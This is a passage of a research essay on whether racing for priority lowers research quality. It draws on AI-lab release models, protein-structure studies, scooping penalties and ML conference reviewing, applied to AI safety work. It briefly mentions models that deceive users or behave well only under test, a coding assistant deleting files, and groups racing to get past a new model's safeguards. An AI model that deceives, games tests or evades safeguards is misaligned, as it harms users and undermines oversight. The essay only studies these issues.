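Companies also have reasons to be safe besides avoiding a shared catastrophe. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed out in 2019 that safer companies can attract customers, protect their reputations and avoid legal liability. A company whose coding assistant deletes customers' files will lose business to safer competitors.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) makes a similar argument. Safety is often hard to separate from product quality, so fierce competition should make companies invest heavily in preventing many kinds of accidents. But they neglect long-term research on rare catastrophes. Customers can't easily tell whether a company has prepared for something that has never happened, and a bankrupt company can't pay for all the damage it caused. The paper also cites reports of leading companies rushing their tests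 for dangerous capabilities.

Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, work out how much liability a company needs. Consider a single company deciding whether to release a system now or test it privately first. Its interests match society's if

(harm to others that it doesn't pay for) / (harm it pays for) = (benefit to customers) / (profit)

If a disaster would do 100 units of damage and customers gain as much as the company earns, the company should have to pay 50 units. If customers gain three times what the company earns, 25 units is enough.

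When two companies compete, even correctly set liability may not prevent an early release, because the first to release gets a larger share of the market. An early release is most likely when the companies' systems are similar. A lead is valuable only if both systems turn out to be safe, since an unsafe rival would have to withdraw anyway, and similar systems are more likely to be both safe or both unsafe.

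Competition can also delay releases. If private testing reveals little, each company may wait to see whether its rival's release goes wrong. In Choi and colleagues' model, as the chance that the systems are unsafe rises, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long. Eventually, neither would release early even if they cooperated.

### Is there anything to win?

The commercial race matters only if being ahead is valuable. The legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that it is. They write mainly about the United States and China, but some of their arguments apply to companies. They argue that AI has no finish line and that knowledge about it spreads quickly. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024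 without explaining how it worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable one four months later. Customers can also switch to another company's model if it is cheaper or more convenient.

In Gan's terms, they think κ is small. If they are right, labs have less to gain from speed and should race less hard. The leaks they describe would also amount to slow, involuntary open publication.

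Choi and colleagues give reasons to expect a larger advantage. Early leaders collect user data that helps them improve their models, and customers may find it hard to leave an AI assistant that has learned their habits. A lab with better models can also use them to build the next ones faster. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI might create a lasting lead, but they expect progress to run into limits on hardware and electricity.

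Even if leads are worth little, managers may not believe it. Companies that overestimated the harm of coming second would hurry more than they needed to, like scientists who overestimate the harm of being scooped. Arbel and Tokson warn that talk of a race can create one, because each side takes the other's investment as proof that it must hurry.

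## Does competition for priority lower quality, and would it do so in AI?

The models of racing predict that people will hurry, but how much quality a team loses by hurrying is an assumption in those models. Measuring that loss requires records of how important a project looked at the start, whether anyone else was working on it, how long it took and how well it was done. Few fields keep all four, but Hill and Stein found them in structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules.

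### How to score a protein structure

A protein is a chain of small building blocks that folds into a shape too small to see under an ordinary microscope. To work out the shape, a biologist usually grows the protein into a crystal, fires X-rays at it, and builds a model of the atoms that fits the resulting pattern. She can improve the crystal by trial and error and the model by repeated adjustment, and she has some freedom to decide when each is good enough.

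Since the late 1990s most journals have required authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 deposits, each the first structure of its protein. They measured four things:

- Potential is the number of citations a structure could be expected to earn, ranked against others. Hill and Stein predicted it from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the species it came from and how many papers scientists had already written about it.
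- A race occurred if a second team had already deposited the same or a very similar protein when the first team's structure became public. The archive keeps deposits hidden until publication, so the second team could not have copied the first.
- Maturation time runs from the X-ray session to the deposit. It leaves out the time spent growing crystals, which can be the slowest step.
- Quality combines three scores: how fine the detail in the X-ray data is, how well the model fits a tenth of the data that the biologist set aside, and how many angles in the chain are physically implausible. The archive calculates or checks all three, so authors cannot inflate them.

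The predictions explain only about 18% of the variation in citation rank, so they are a rough measure of potential. The quality measure is unusually good because it does not depend on how famous the protein or its discoverer is.

### Important proteins have worse structures

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with proteins at the 10th. Among university and company groups, the high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, up from about 6%. Teams finished these proteins' structures more than two months faster, and the structures' quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop that large would move a structure from the median to about the 24th percentile.

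To test whether important proteins are lower in quality because they are harder to solve, Hill and Stein adjusted for each protein's size, which strongly predicts quality. This reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap doesn't seem to arise because careless scientists choose important proteins, either. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same senior scientist, a gap of about half a standard deviation remained, although the difference in time became too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

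Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from structural genomics groups, which governments fund to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins for other scientists to use. These groups care less about priority. Only 19% of their structures appear in a published paper, compared with 83% for other groups. If important proteins were harder to solve for some hidden reason, structural genomics groups should have the same trouble with them, so Hill and Stein measured how much more quality fell for important proteins among the groups that compete.

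| Change from low-potential to high-potential proteins | University and company groups | Structural genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maturation time | 2.5 months shorter | 1.8 months longer | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.7 lower | 0.3 lower | 0.4 |

The last column is Hill and Stein's preferred estimate of the effect of competition. They consider it conservative, because structural genomics groups publish some papers and may also race a little. If so, part of the 0.3 is due to competition too.

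On average, the structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than the other groups, largely because they seldom had a paper to write. University scientists typically held a structure back until they had a draft ready to submit. The reward for publishing may therefore have delayed the release of most structures, even though it made scientists hurry with the important ones.

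### Weak points in the protein evidence

The most direct test found no statistically detectable loss of quality among racing teams. Teams that turned out to be in a race finished about five months sooner than other teams, and their structures were only 0.018 standard deviations worse, with a standard error of 0.028.

Hill and Stein's explanation is that scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and actual races are a poor guide to those fears. Some teams hurry when they have no rival, and others are racing without knowing it. This measurement error makes a real effect look smaller than it is. But the same measure showed a clear difference in time, so it is a little surprising that it showed none in quality. Perhaps stronger teams enter more races, and their skill masks the loss of quality. Or racing teams may save time on writing the paper, which the archive's quality scores don't cover.

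To get around the problem, Hill and Stein used the fact that human proteins attract more competition than similar proteins from other species. Human proteins are 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race, and a difference of that size is associated with about two months less work and a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in quality. Scaling up the estimates to compare no chance of a race with a certain one gives a loss of seven standard deviations in quality and more than five years less work. The average project takes less than two years, so these figures cannot be literally true. Hill and Stein acknowledge that their data contain no differences in competition that large.

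This method also assumes that a protein's species affects the quality of its structure only through competition. Human proteins are not more complex than the others, which supports this assumption. But drug researchers may be able to use even a rough structure of a human protein, so a team that isn't worried about rivals might still publish one early.

Journals could produce the same pattern if they accepted rougher work on more important proteins. The comparison with structural genomics groups does not rule this out, because those groups rarely need to get their work accepted by a journal. Hill and Stein found that quality falls with potential even among structures published in the same journal, but one would expect this result if each journal accepts papers that are either very important or very well done.

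The evidence still favours some effect of competition, since the differences in time and quality are both in the direction the model predicts and are much weaker or absent where priority matters less. The size of the effect is less certain. What's New Under the Sun's *How bad is publish-or-perish for the quality of science?*, a newsletter article about a 2020 draft of the study, notes that the time spent on a structure falls only from roughly 1.9 years to 1.7. It concludes that the incentives are worth improving but that science is not "irredeemably broken".

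### What scientists say they would do

Competition among the protein teams was not randomly assigned, so Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Some read that another team was almost certainly working on something very similar, and others read that this was very unlikely. Just over 3,000 biologists received the survey and 309 completed it.

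Those who imagined a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for the rest. Both groups also said which of six checks they would do before submitting, including replicating key experiments, reviewing their code and proofreading. Hill and Stein gave one point for a yes and half a point for a maybe. The average score was 3.4% lower among those who imagined a rival. Their scores for replicating the main experiment and running additional ones, which probably matter most, were between 5% and 10% lower.

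These biologists planned to save a third of the time while keeping nearly all the checks. Some may have meant to work longer hours or put other projects aside, which is how defenders of competition hope people will respond. They may also have been reluctant to admit they would skip a check, and yes-or-no answers cannot show whether someone would do a check less thoroughly.

A separate question tested whether important work attracts more rivals. Biologists who expected their imaginary paper to appear in a top journal put the chance of a rival at 72%, compared with 57% among those who expected a middling journal.

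Hill and Stein then extended the survey to nine other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and received 8,237 complete responses in total. In every field, scientists asked to imagine a rival planned to finish sooner. In nearly every field they also planned fewer checks, and the reduction was about as large as in structural biology. Scientists in every field expected more rivals on more important projects, but this link was strongest in structural biology, so competition should harm important work less in the other fields. None of the fields was in computing. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted replied, and people who worry about being scooped may have been more likely to answer.

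### How much of the loss others repair

A rough structure may be enough to show what a protein does, but drug designers need finer detail. About 35% of the structures from university and company groups fall short of one common standard for drug design.

Other scientists often solve the same protein structure again. Hill and Stein found that the best later versions closed about 75% of the gap between the quality of the original structures and the quality they would have expected from a structural genomics group. The first improvement took an average of 3.1 years to appear, and the best one took 4.1 years.

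The lasting harm is therefore mostly delay and repeated work. Each new attempt at a structure costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that repeated work has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971, depending on which later deposits count as repairs. Using other estimates of the cost per structure widens the range to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion. For comparison, the Human Genome Project cost about $3 billion.

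These totals assume that scientists would not have repeated the work if the first team had taken more time. Some probably would have repeated it anyway once they had better equipment, and the highest figures include repeats that did not improve on the original. The order of magnitude is therefore more informative than any single number.

A similar delay would be much more serious in AI safety. If an error about a safeguard took three years to correct, companies would by then probably have replaced the models the safeguard was meant to protect.

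### What a beaten team loses

A scientist has reason to hurry only if she loses something by coming second. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured that loss in 1,611 races from the same archive. In each race, the losing team had already deposited its structure when the winner's became public. The winning and losing structures were about equally good, so the order of release probably explains most of the difference in how other scientists received them.

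The losing papers got 21% fewer citations than the winning papers over five years, which gave them 44% of each pair's total. Losing teams still published 85% of their structures, but their papers were about 20% less likely to appear in a leading journal. Most of the citation gap came from this difference in journals. A losing paper got only about 4% fewer citations than a winning paper in the same journal.

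Losing also affected careers, especially for newcomers. Over the next five years, newcomers on losing teams received 34% fewer citations for their other work than newcomers on winning teams, and were 12% less likely to publish anything in the life sciences. Experienced scientists who lost received 16% fewer citations, and nearly all of them kept publishing.

Scientists overestimate the penalty for being scooped. In a survey of 822 structural biologists, the average respondent thought that a scooped paper would get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, when it really gets about 21% fewer. In the earlier worked example of two rival teams, if the teams believed that the second would get 41% of the winner's reward instead of the actual 79%, they would publish after about 8 months instead of 12, and quality would fall from 87% to 73%. Nearly half of their haste would then come from overestimating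 the penalty. This calculation treats citations as the whole reward, which they are not, and newcomers may have more reason than professors to fear being scooped.

The penalty also grows with the delay. Papers that came out within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those that came out about eight months later lost roughly half. A team days from finishing therefore has little to gain by skipping its last few checks, at least if journals have not yet rejected its paper.

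Some losing teams did more thorough work afterwards. Teams that learned they had been scooped before they deposited their structures took 1.4 years longer to release their results than teams scooped later. They added more proteins, wrote more about what the protein does, and often used the winner's structure to help build their own. Hill and Stein could observe only the teams that carried on, and others may have given up.

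### Would the same thing happen in AI safety?

Hill and Stein set out three conditions that another field would have to meet for their result to apply. Researchers must agree in advance on which projects are important, or the important ones will not attract more rivals. Coming second must carry a real penalty. Quality must also grow with the time people spend, as it does when someone steadily refines a model of a protein.

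Agreement is the most doubtful of these for AI safety. Structural biologists can look up which protein structures nobody has solved. AI safety researchers have no such list, and they disagree about whether it is more useful to study a model's inner workings, test its behaviour or limit what it can do. Even two teams that choose the same problem may not be competing for the same result. Hill and Stein explain in *Scooped!* that they could not have done their study in economics, because two papers on the minimum wage may differ so much in methods and settings that neither makes the other redundant. Much safety research is probably like that. But some of it has a single obvious target. For example, when a company releases a widely used model, several groups may try to be first to get past its safeguards.

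No one seems to have measured how much a team loses by finishing second in AI safety. Readers have more reason to cite a second detector for deceptive models than a second structure of the same protein, because the detector may use another method or cover other models, while the protein structure has one right answer. But interest in a model fades quickly, so a delay of a few months could be damaging. Hill and Stein's survey also suggests that researchers may hurry even if the real penalty is small. Some AI researchers told Zhou and colleagues that they feared being scooped, which is enough to create pressure.

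How much extra time improves the work depends on the task. A team testing a detector can nearly always improve the result by running more checks, but six more months might not help a team looking for a new way to define deception, because its best idea may come in the first week or not at all. Waiting also won't get a university team access to a model that a company doesn't let outsiders examine.

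So Hill and Stein's result should carry over best to popular, well-defined safety questions that require slow, repetitive checks, such as whether a well-known safeguard works. Their evidence gives little reason to expect racing to damage exploratory work, where few people are after the same result, though pressure to publish many papers could still do harm there. Even where the result does carry over, the figure of 0.4 standard deviations describes proteins, and there is no good way to convert it into a number of missed dangers.

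### When a computer can check the result

In mathematics, competition is intense but checking results takes little effort. Mathematicians agree on many of the most important open problems, and the first person to solve one gets most of the credit.

In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the most famous questions in mathematics, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof, which shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

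The dispute is about who deserves recognition. Readers do not have to wonder whether 88 hours was long enough to get the proof right, because a computer has checked it. For this kind of check, someone writes the proof in a formal language and a program verifies every step. The program cannot check whether the explanation is clear, whether the authors credited the right people, or whether the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask, so haste can still cause problems with all three.

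A month later OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts reporting progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) for errors in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The number of errors found on the first day is a poor guide to how many remain. The Xena Project reported in November 2026 that about 45% of the manuscripts came with proofs that a computer could check. Readers have to find any mistakes in the others themselves. Still, the three withdrawals came much faster than the better protein structure, which took three years to appear.

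Apart from reports of specific flaws, few safety claims are as easy to check. A claim about how often a safeguard fails needs a lot of testing. Suppose a team says that its filter misses fewer than one dangerous request in 1,000. If the filter really missed exactly one in 1,000, it would still have about a 5% chance of passing 3,000 tests without a single miss:

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

So a checker needs about 3,000 tests with no dangerous answers to support the claim with 95% confidence. Running the tests may be easy, but someone has to write 3,000 realistic requests and decide which answers are dangerous. The calculation also assumes that real requests resemble the test requests, and an attacker will look for ones that do not.

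A claim that a model will not deceive its users is even harder to prove. A computer cannot prove it until somebody defines deception precisely, and the definition might miss the cases that matter. A model might also behave well in tests and badly elsewhere.

Using a result does not always reveal the error either. What's New Under the Sun describes Michaël Bikard's study of 39 discoveries that academic and company scientists made independently. Inventors' patents were 23% less likely to cite the academic paper than the company paper. One biotechnology scientist told Bikard that company research was more trustworthy because any error would eventually make the drug fail. That reasoning works less well for safeguards against rare disasters. A company could rely on a faulty safeguard for years without seeing it fail, and conclude that it worked.

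### A study that could settle the question for machine learning

Machine learning has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. Researchers rarely record when a project began, and they have no agreed score for the quality of the work. An experiment could record start dates and define a quality score.

A funder could recruit 200 teams, pair them up, and give each pair a well-defined task, such as building a detector for one kind of deception. In half the pairs, chosen at random, the team that submitted first would get the first publication and most of the prize. In the other half, the two teams would share the credit equally if both finished within six months. Every team would get the same computing budget and keep a log of its hours and checks.

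The organisers would measure quality by running each detector on models that no team had seen. A separate group would rebuild some of the detectors from the written descriptions to check whether the results replicate.

An experiment needs about 98 teams under each rule to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, assuming that the teams' results are independent. Detecting an effect half as large would require nearly 400 teams under each rule. If a smaller experiment found no difference, that would be only weak evidence that the rules have the same effect.

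The organisers could also test whether competition lowers quality most on important problems. They would offer larger rewards for some tasks, let teams choose what to work on, and see whether the better-rewarded tasks attracted more rivals and worse work. They would need to let the number of competitors vary instead of fixing it at two.

Finally, they should publish every detector and record how long outsiders take to find and repair its faults, since quick repairs could still make racing worthwhile. If racing teams finished sooner and their detectors worked just as well on unseen models, the argument that haste lowers quality would be wrong for this kind of research.

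A prize lasting half a year cannot reproduce the pressure of a career, so researchers should also study real papers. They could find pairs of teams that published nearly the same result within a few months of each other and rerun their code on newer models. They could then compare the results with those from similar work by government researchers, who don't need to publish to keep their jobs. This comparison would share some of the protein study's weaknesses, but it would cover people who had years of their careers at stake.

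## Do machine learning conferences and preprints reward haste?

Machine learning rewards haste if researchers can expect more credit for a rough paper now than for a sounder one later. The very rapid growth in the number of papers doesn't by itself show this, though people often cite it as evidence. A field also produces more papers when more people join it, and the newcomers may be as careful as everyone else.

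### More papers and more people

*Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) counts 2,978 submissions to the ICLR conference in 2021 and 18,790 in 2026. These are "effective" submissions, which exclude papers that the conference rejected without review for breaking its rules and papers that authors withdrew before at least three reviewers had assessed them. ICLR (2026) includes both groups and gives a higher total for 2026, 19,525. The two counts for 2026 don't reconcile exactly, partly because ICLR's own categories add up to 59 more than its total.

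The other two main conferences have grown quickly too. The figures below come from fact sheets by ICLR (2026), ICML (2026) and NeurIPS (2025), from Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview*, and from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025).

| Conference | Earlier submissions | Later submissions | Share accepted in the later year |
|---|---|---|---|
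| ICLR | 11,603 (2025) | 19,525 (2026) | 27% |
| ICML | 12,107 (2025) | 24,661 (2026) | 27% |
| NeurIPS | 9,467 (2020) | 21,575 (2025) | 25% |

Reviewers have not kept up. Between 2025 and 2026, ICLR's submissions rose by 68% and its reviewers by only 18%.

Chen and colleagues found that the number of AI faculty nearly doubled over a decade while papers per faculty member more than doubled, so new people and higher output per person contributed about equally to this growth. In other areas of computing, output per person stayed fairly stable. But higher output per professor need not mean haste, because a professor who takes on twice as many students can put her name on twice as many papers without anyone working faster.

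Some newcomers show clearer signs of haste. In a post about its rules for 2027, ICLR reports that about 20% of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review for the conference. Among papers that reached full review, the conference accepted these submissions at about half the rate of papers with an author on its programme committee. The organisers say many of these submissions were excellent, but others were clearly poor or written by AI. They add that competition for jobs makes even established researchers feel pressed to use AI tools to produce far more papers than anyone can review.

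AI tools don't have to make research worse. Tang and colleagues cite a finding that access to a language model cuts professional writing time by about 40%. A researcher could use the time she saves to check her results, but an employer who counts papers encourages her to start another paper instead.

Fewer than 0.2% of ICLR's authors submitted more than 20 papers in 2026, and many of them had acceptance rates well below the average. They may still have more papers accepted than authors who submit fewer. For example, an author who submits 24 papers with a 15% acceptance rate would have 3.6 accepted on average, while one who submits four careful papers with a 40% rate would have 1.6. A hiring committee that looks only at accepted papers will prefer the first author.

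### Why it can pay to submit early

Reviewers' judgements vary so much that a researcher may do better by submitting a paper repeatedly than by improving it first. In NeurIPS's 2014 experiment, two panels disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers they both reviewed, so about half the papers one panel accepted would have been rejected by the other. If each panel had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, they would have disagreed about 37.5% of them. Xu and colleagues report that subjective judgement accounted for about half the variation in scores in the experiment.

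An invented example shows how this can favour haste. Suppose a paper is better than three-quarters of the submissions, the conference accepts a quarter, and half the variation in scores is luck. The paper then has about a 39% chance of acceptance. Four months of further checks would raise its quality by 0.4 standard deviations, the effect that Hill and Stein estimated for competition in protein research. If reviewers notice the improvement, the chance of acceptance rises to 55%. A similar conference has its deadline at the end of those four months.

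| Plan | Chance of acceptance at either conference |
|---|---|
| Submit now, and resubmit unchanged if rejected | 63% |
| Do the checks first, and submit once in four months | 55% |
| Submit now, and do the checks only if rejected | 72% |

The last plan gives the best odds of publication, but in 39% of cases the paper is published without the checks. The first plan leaves the researcher four months for another project. If reviewers can't tell whether she did the checks, she gains nothing by doing them, and waiting gives her only a 39% chance of publication.

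More accurate reviewing would help. If luck accounted for a fifth of the variation instead of half, doing the checks first would give a 74% chance of acceptance, compared with 68% for resubmitting the unchanged paper. Submitting early and improving the paper only after a rejection would still be the best plan, at 85%, because the example assumes that a rejection does the author no harm. In practice it can, because ICLR makes rejected papers public, with their authors' names, once reviewing ends.

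Chen and colleagues say AI research often goes out of date within seven months, and that a rejected paper is often no longer novel enough for the next conference. This makes resubmission less attractive, but it hurts a team that delays submission to check its work just as much.

It is unclear whether conference growth has made decisions more random. When NeurIPS repeated its 2014 experiment in 2021, the panels disagreed no more often than before, although there were five times as many submissions. Xu and colleagues nevertheless cite the repeat as evidence that arbitrariness grew with the conference. Tang and colleagues' estimates, from ICLR data for 2017 to 2025, suggest that scores became noisier as submissions rose. They also report that, based on the 2021 experiment, making a conference more selective would make its decisions more arbitrary.

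### Do preprints make the pressure worse?

Preprints could reduce haste, since authors who have secured an early date can take their time over further checks and post a revised version. But preprints also make small leads matter more. A week of extra checks can now decide who is first, which seldom happened when priority depended on months of unpredictable reviewing. One doctoral student told Zhou and colleagues about two very similar papers that appeared on arXiv two days apart.

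Researchers have also begun posting papers earlier. The same student, who works on language processing, said people in his field used to wait until a conference had accepted a paper before posting it. ACL, a leading language processing conference, then dropped a rule requiring authors to stay anonymous for two months before submitting. Other participants also said they posted earlier as their careers went on.

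A team that posts its paper when it submits, instead of on acceptance, has done the same amount of work before submitting. Posting earlier shortens the research only if authors post before they would otherwise have submitted, or if seeing other people's preprints makes them hurry. Some participants described the second effect. One said that if he waited a few months, the problem might no longer be interesting or somebody might have overtaken his results. Another said that every year of delay loses citations, because people who need something to cite will cite someone else.

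Zhou and colleagues also cite research showing that authors usually make only minor changes between a preprint and the published paper. That could mean the preprints were already sound, or that authors usually don't add checks they left out of the first version.

One doctoral student said that researchers used to be able to spend a year on a good problem and make the work solid, but "now we sort of have to look for some low-hanging fruit". Critics of counting papers would predict this change, although he blamed the speed of the field and the hype on social media.

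Ten of the 15 participants worried that nobody checks preprints, and one complained of exaggerated claims and unfinished work. But eight thought that neither preprints nor published papers were of higher quality by default, mostly because they had little faith in reviewers.

The interviews show that the pressure exists but not how common it is. Zhou and colleagues found most participants by emailing them directly, and seven of the 15 were doctoral students. Four studied how people use computers rather than AI itself. Thirteen participants described a culture of fast production, but even if the sample had been random, the share of all researchers holding that view could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%. For a remark made by a single participant, such as the one about low-hanging fruit, the range would be from under 1% to about a third. Zhou and colleagues also didn't compare what people said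 with the quality of their papers or study safety researchers separately.

### Does it pay to be early to a new topic?

Xu and colleagues studied 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026. They used software to sort the papers into topics by title and abstract, then checked whether papers with the same average reviewer score were equally likely to be accepted.

Among papers that scored about 5 out of 10, the conference accepted 53% in the five most favoured topics and 7% in the five least favoured. This comparison exaggerates the difference because it uses only the extremes and combines six years in which standards changed. Between 2024 and 2026, the score that gave a paper an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.3 to 1.1 points in every broad area that Xu and colleagues could track. A topic whose papers mostly date from 2026 will therefore look favoured at any given score.

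Xu and colleagues also report that in 2026 alone, the typical gap in acceptance rates between two topics at that score was about 6 percentage points. Much of this could be luck, since the typical gap would still be about 5 points if every topic had 80 papers at that score, each with a 50% chance of acceptance. A test of all the topics together gives better evidence. After accounting for each paper's score and year, topic still helped to predict acceptance. In the strictest version of the test, chance alone would produce a result that strong about 3% of the time.

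In the comparison most relevant to haste, Xu and colleagues compared ten emerging topics, which had almost no papers in 2023 but at least 50 by 2026, with ten that were established by 2021 and had since grown slowly or shrunk.

| Share of submissions that ICLR accepted | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten emerging topics | 40.5% | 32.5% |
| All topics | 32.2% | 28.5% |
| Ten established topics | 27.5% | 24.6% |

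The fastest-growing of these topics was test-time scaling, or giving a model more computing power while it works on an answer. ICLR received 34 papers on it in 2025 and accepted 56%. In 2026 it received 323 and accepted 37.5%. A team that spent an extra year on its paper therefore had a lower chance of acceptance, unless the extra work improved the paper enough to compensate.

Part of this pattern probably comes from how Xu and colleagues chose the topics. They counted a topic as emerging only if it had grown a lot by 2026, and a topic is more likely to grow if its first papers are good. Promising topics that failed to grow are missing from the list, so a researcher who rushes into a new topic can't count on a 56% chance.

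Higher acceptance rates for new topics do not show that ICLR tolerates weaker work on them. Xu and colleagues stress that papers with equal scores may differ in quality. New topics might attract stronger researchers, or stricter reviewers whose 5 is equivalent to another reviewer's 6. If reviewers accepted weaker evidence in return for novel ideas, the topics that were easier to get into should have had lower thresholds for soundness but higher ones for contribution. But these topics had lower thresholds for both. This is evidence against a simple trade of soundness for novelty, although communities may also use these scales differently.

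The 2026 scores also call for some caution because of a security breach. Someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors and reviewers. Reports of threats and harassment followed, so ICLR reset every score to its value before authors replied to their reviews. It also assigned new area chairs, the senior researchers who weigh the reviews of each paper. The reset may help explain why scores were so much lower than in 2025, but it should have affected comparisons between topics within 2026 less.

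Xu and colleagues don't single out AI safety or alignment as a topic. The closest topic they do single out is probably hallucination mitigation, which means stopping models from making things up. ICLR accepted 41% of the 39 papers on it in 2025 and 29% of the 108 in 2026, which was about average for the conference. Papers labelled as concerning society and fairness did unusually badly in 2024, but authors chose that label themselves, and Xu and colleagues warn that its meaning may have been unclear.

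If safety follows the general pattern, the pressure to publish quickly depends on the research question. A team with a new kind of safeguard has reason to publish before the topic gets crowded. A student who spends a year checking whether an old safety test still works has nothing to gain by being early, and her chances of acceptance may be below average whenever she submits.

### Have reviewers become less careful?

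Many researchers believe that reviews have got worse as conferences have grown. Kuznetsov, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Is Peer Review Really in Decline?*, tested this with reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language-processing conferences. They took about 1,000 reviews from each conference in each year and measured six things:

- how long the review was
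- how many separate points it made
- how many requests it made of the authors
- how often it referred to a specific part of the paper
- how easily the authors could act on its criticisms, as rated by a language model
- how clearly it tied those criticisms to the paper, as rated by the same model

They combined the six into one score, which agreed moderately to strongly with human judges' ratings. The lowest-scoring review consisted only of "I will add it tomorrow", and the reviewer never added anything more. The highest-scoring review was ten pages long, and the paper's authors offered the reviewer co-authorship.

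Neither the typical review nor the worst tenth of reviews got consistently worse at any of the three. This counts against the idea that reviewing is already breaking down under the number of submissions, as it might in Liu and colleagues' game, where careless authors and hurried reviewers encourage each other.

The complaints could still be justified. Kuznetsov and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that more people receive bad reviews even if the proportion of bad reviews stays the same. ICLR collected 76,139 reviews in 2026, so if one in ten was poor, authors received more than 7,600 poor reviews. The data are also incomplete, because NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree, and neither NeurIPS nor ACL Rolling Review has public reviews from before 2021.

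A more serious problem is that none of the six measures shows whether the reviewer found the paper's mistakes. A reviewer might ask for five extra experiments, cite the right page each time, and fail to notice that the main result is wrong. AI makes the measures harder to interpret, because a language model can easily write a long review with many specific requests. In 2026 ICLR ran two AI detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written. If reviewers increasingly leave the work to AI, Kuznetsov and colleagues' score could stay level or rise while people read papers less carefully.

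### What errors in papers can reveal

The organisers of ICLR 2026 found that many submissions cited work that did not exist or gave badly wrong details of the work they cited, which is a direct sign of skipped checks. They attribute these errors to authors' use of language models. Software looked up every reference, and at least three people examined each paper it flagged. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed case. It rejected 779 papers without review for all reasons combined, so it confirmed invented references in at most 4% of submissions.

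Checking that a reference exists takes a minute. Authors who don't do it have probably skipped slower checks as well, but their experiments may still be sound. The invented references also don't show what caused the carelessness, which could come from racing a rival or from producing papers in bulk with no rival. ICLR doesn't say how many of these papers concerned safety.

Other errors are harder to see and would do more damage in a safety paper. One is data leakage, which occurs when material used to test a system also appears in its training data. If that happened to the invented team's deception detector, it might have memorised some of the test conversations, and it would look more accurate than it is.

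Selective reporting can have the same effect. Suppose the detector is no better than a simpler method, and each of ten benchmarks is equally likely to favour either one. The detector then has a 62% chance of beating the simpler method on at least five of them. A team that reports only five wins can make the detector look like a clear improvement, and reviewers won't know about the other five benchmarks. Chen and colleagues warn that intense competition encourages this kind of manipulation.

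Even a high rate of such errors would not prove that haste causes them. People also leak data because they don't understand the problem, and a team with plenty of time can still hide its bad results. To separate haste from other causes, someone would have to compare similar papers whose authors had different amounts of time.

### Following the same work under different deadlines

The randomness in conference decisions would help with such a comparison. When ICLR accepts one of two papers that are about equally good and rejects the other, the rejected paper's team gets several more months, by luck, before the next deadline. Because ICLR publishes its reviews and rejected submissions, researchers could find hundreds of borderline papers and trace what happened to them.

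Researchers could first compare each paper that ICLR rejected with the version that another conference later accepted, and record whether the authors added experiments, corrected errors or weakened their claims. An independent group would then rerun the code for the papers that ICLR accepted and for the final versions of those it rejected. If extra time improves research, the final versions of the rejected papers should contain fewer errors than the papers ICLR accepted.

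The comparison would have to be between papers on the same topic, since standards may differ between topics. Even this comparison could mislead, because authors abandon some rejected papers, probably the weaker ones, which would make the surviving papers look better. A resubmitted paper has also been through two sets of reviewers, so any improvement might come from their advice rather than the extra time.

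A conference could avoid both problems by giving extra time at random. Authors would register their projects, and a lottery would give half of them six more weeks. Suppose that reruns would find a serious error in 20% of papers written to the normal deadline and 15% of those with the extension. The organisers would need to rerun about 900 papers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Those 1,800 papers would be less than a tenth of ICLR's 2026 submissions, but rerunning them would be a lot of work.

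The organisers should also ask authors what they did with the extra weeks. If most ran checks they had planned to skip, the deadline was causing haste. If most instead left the paper as it was and started another, a later deadline would achieve little, because the pressure to publish more papers would remain. Teams worried about being beaten by a rival might ignore the extension and post a preprint immediately, which would suggest that the race for priority was causing their haste.

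The sample would need a higher proportion of safety papers than the conference has, so that there are enough to analyse separately. Rerunning about 290 papers from each group would be enough to detect a fall in the proportion with serious errors from 30% to 20%. If a paper proposes a safeguard, the team doing the reruns should also test it on models released after the paper was written, since it would have to protect those models.

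## Do citations and hiring draw researchers towards safety problems or away from them?

Deadlines and reviewers affect how long a team spends on a paper after it has chosen a subject. Whether the desire for credit leads researchers to choose safety depends on how many citations and job offers safety papers earn compared with other AI papers. Some safety problems may also earn more credit than others.

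### How much AI research is about safety

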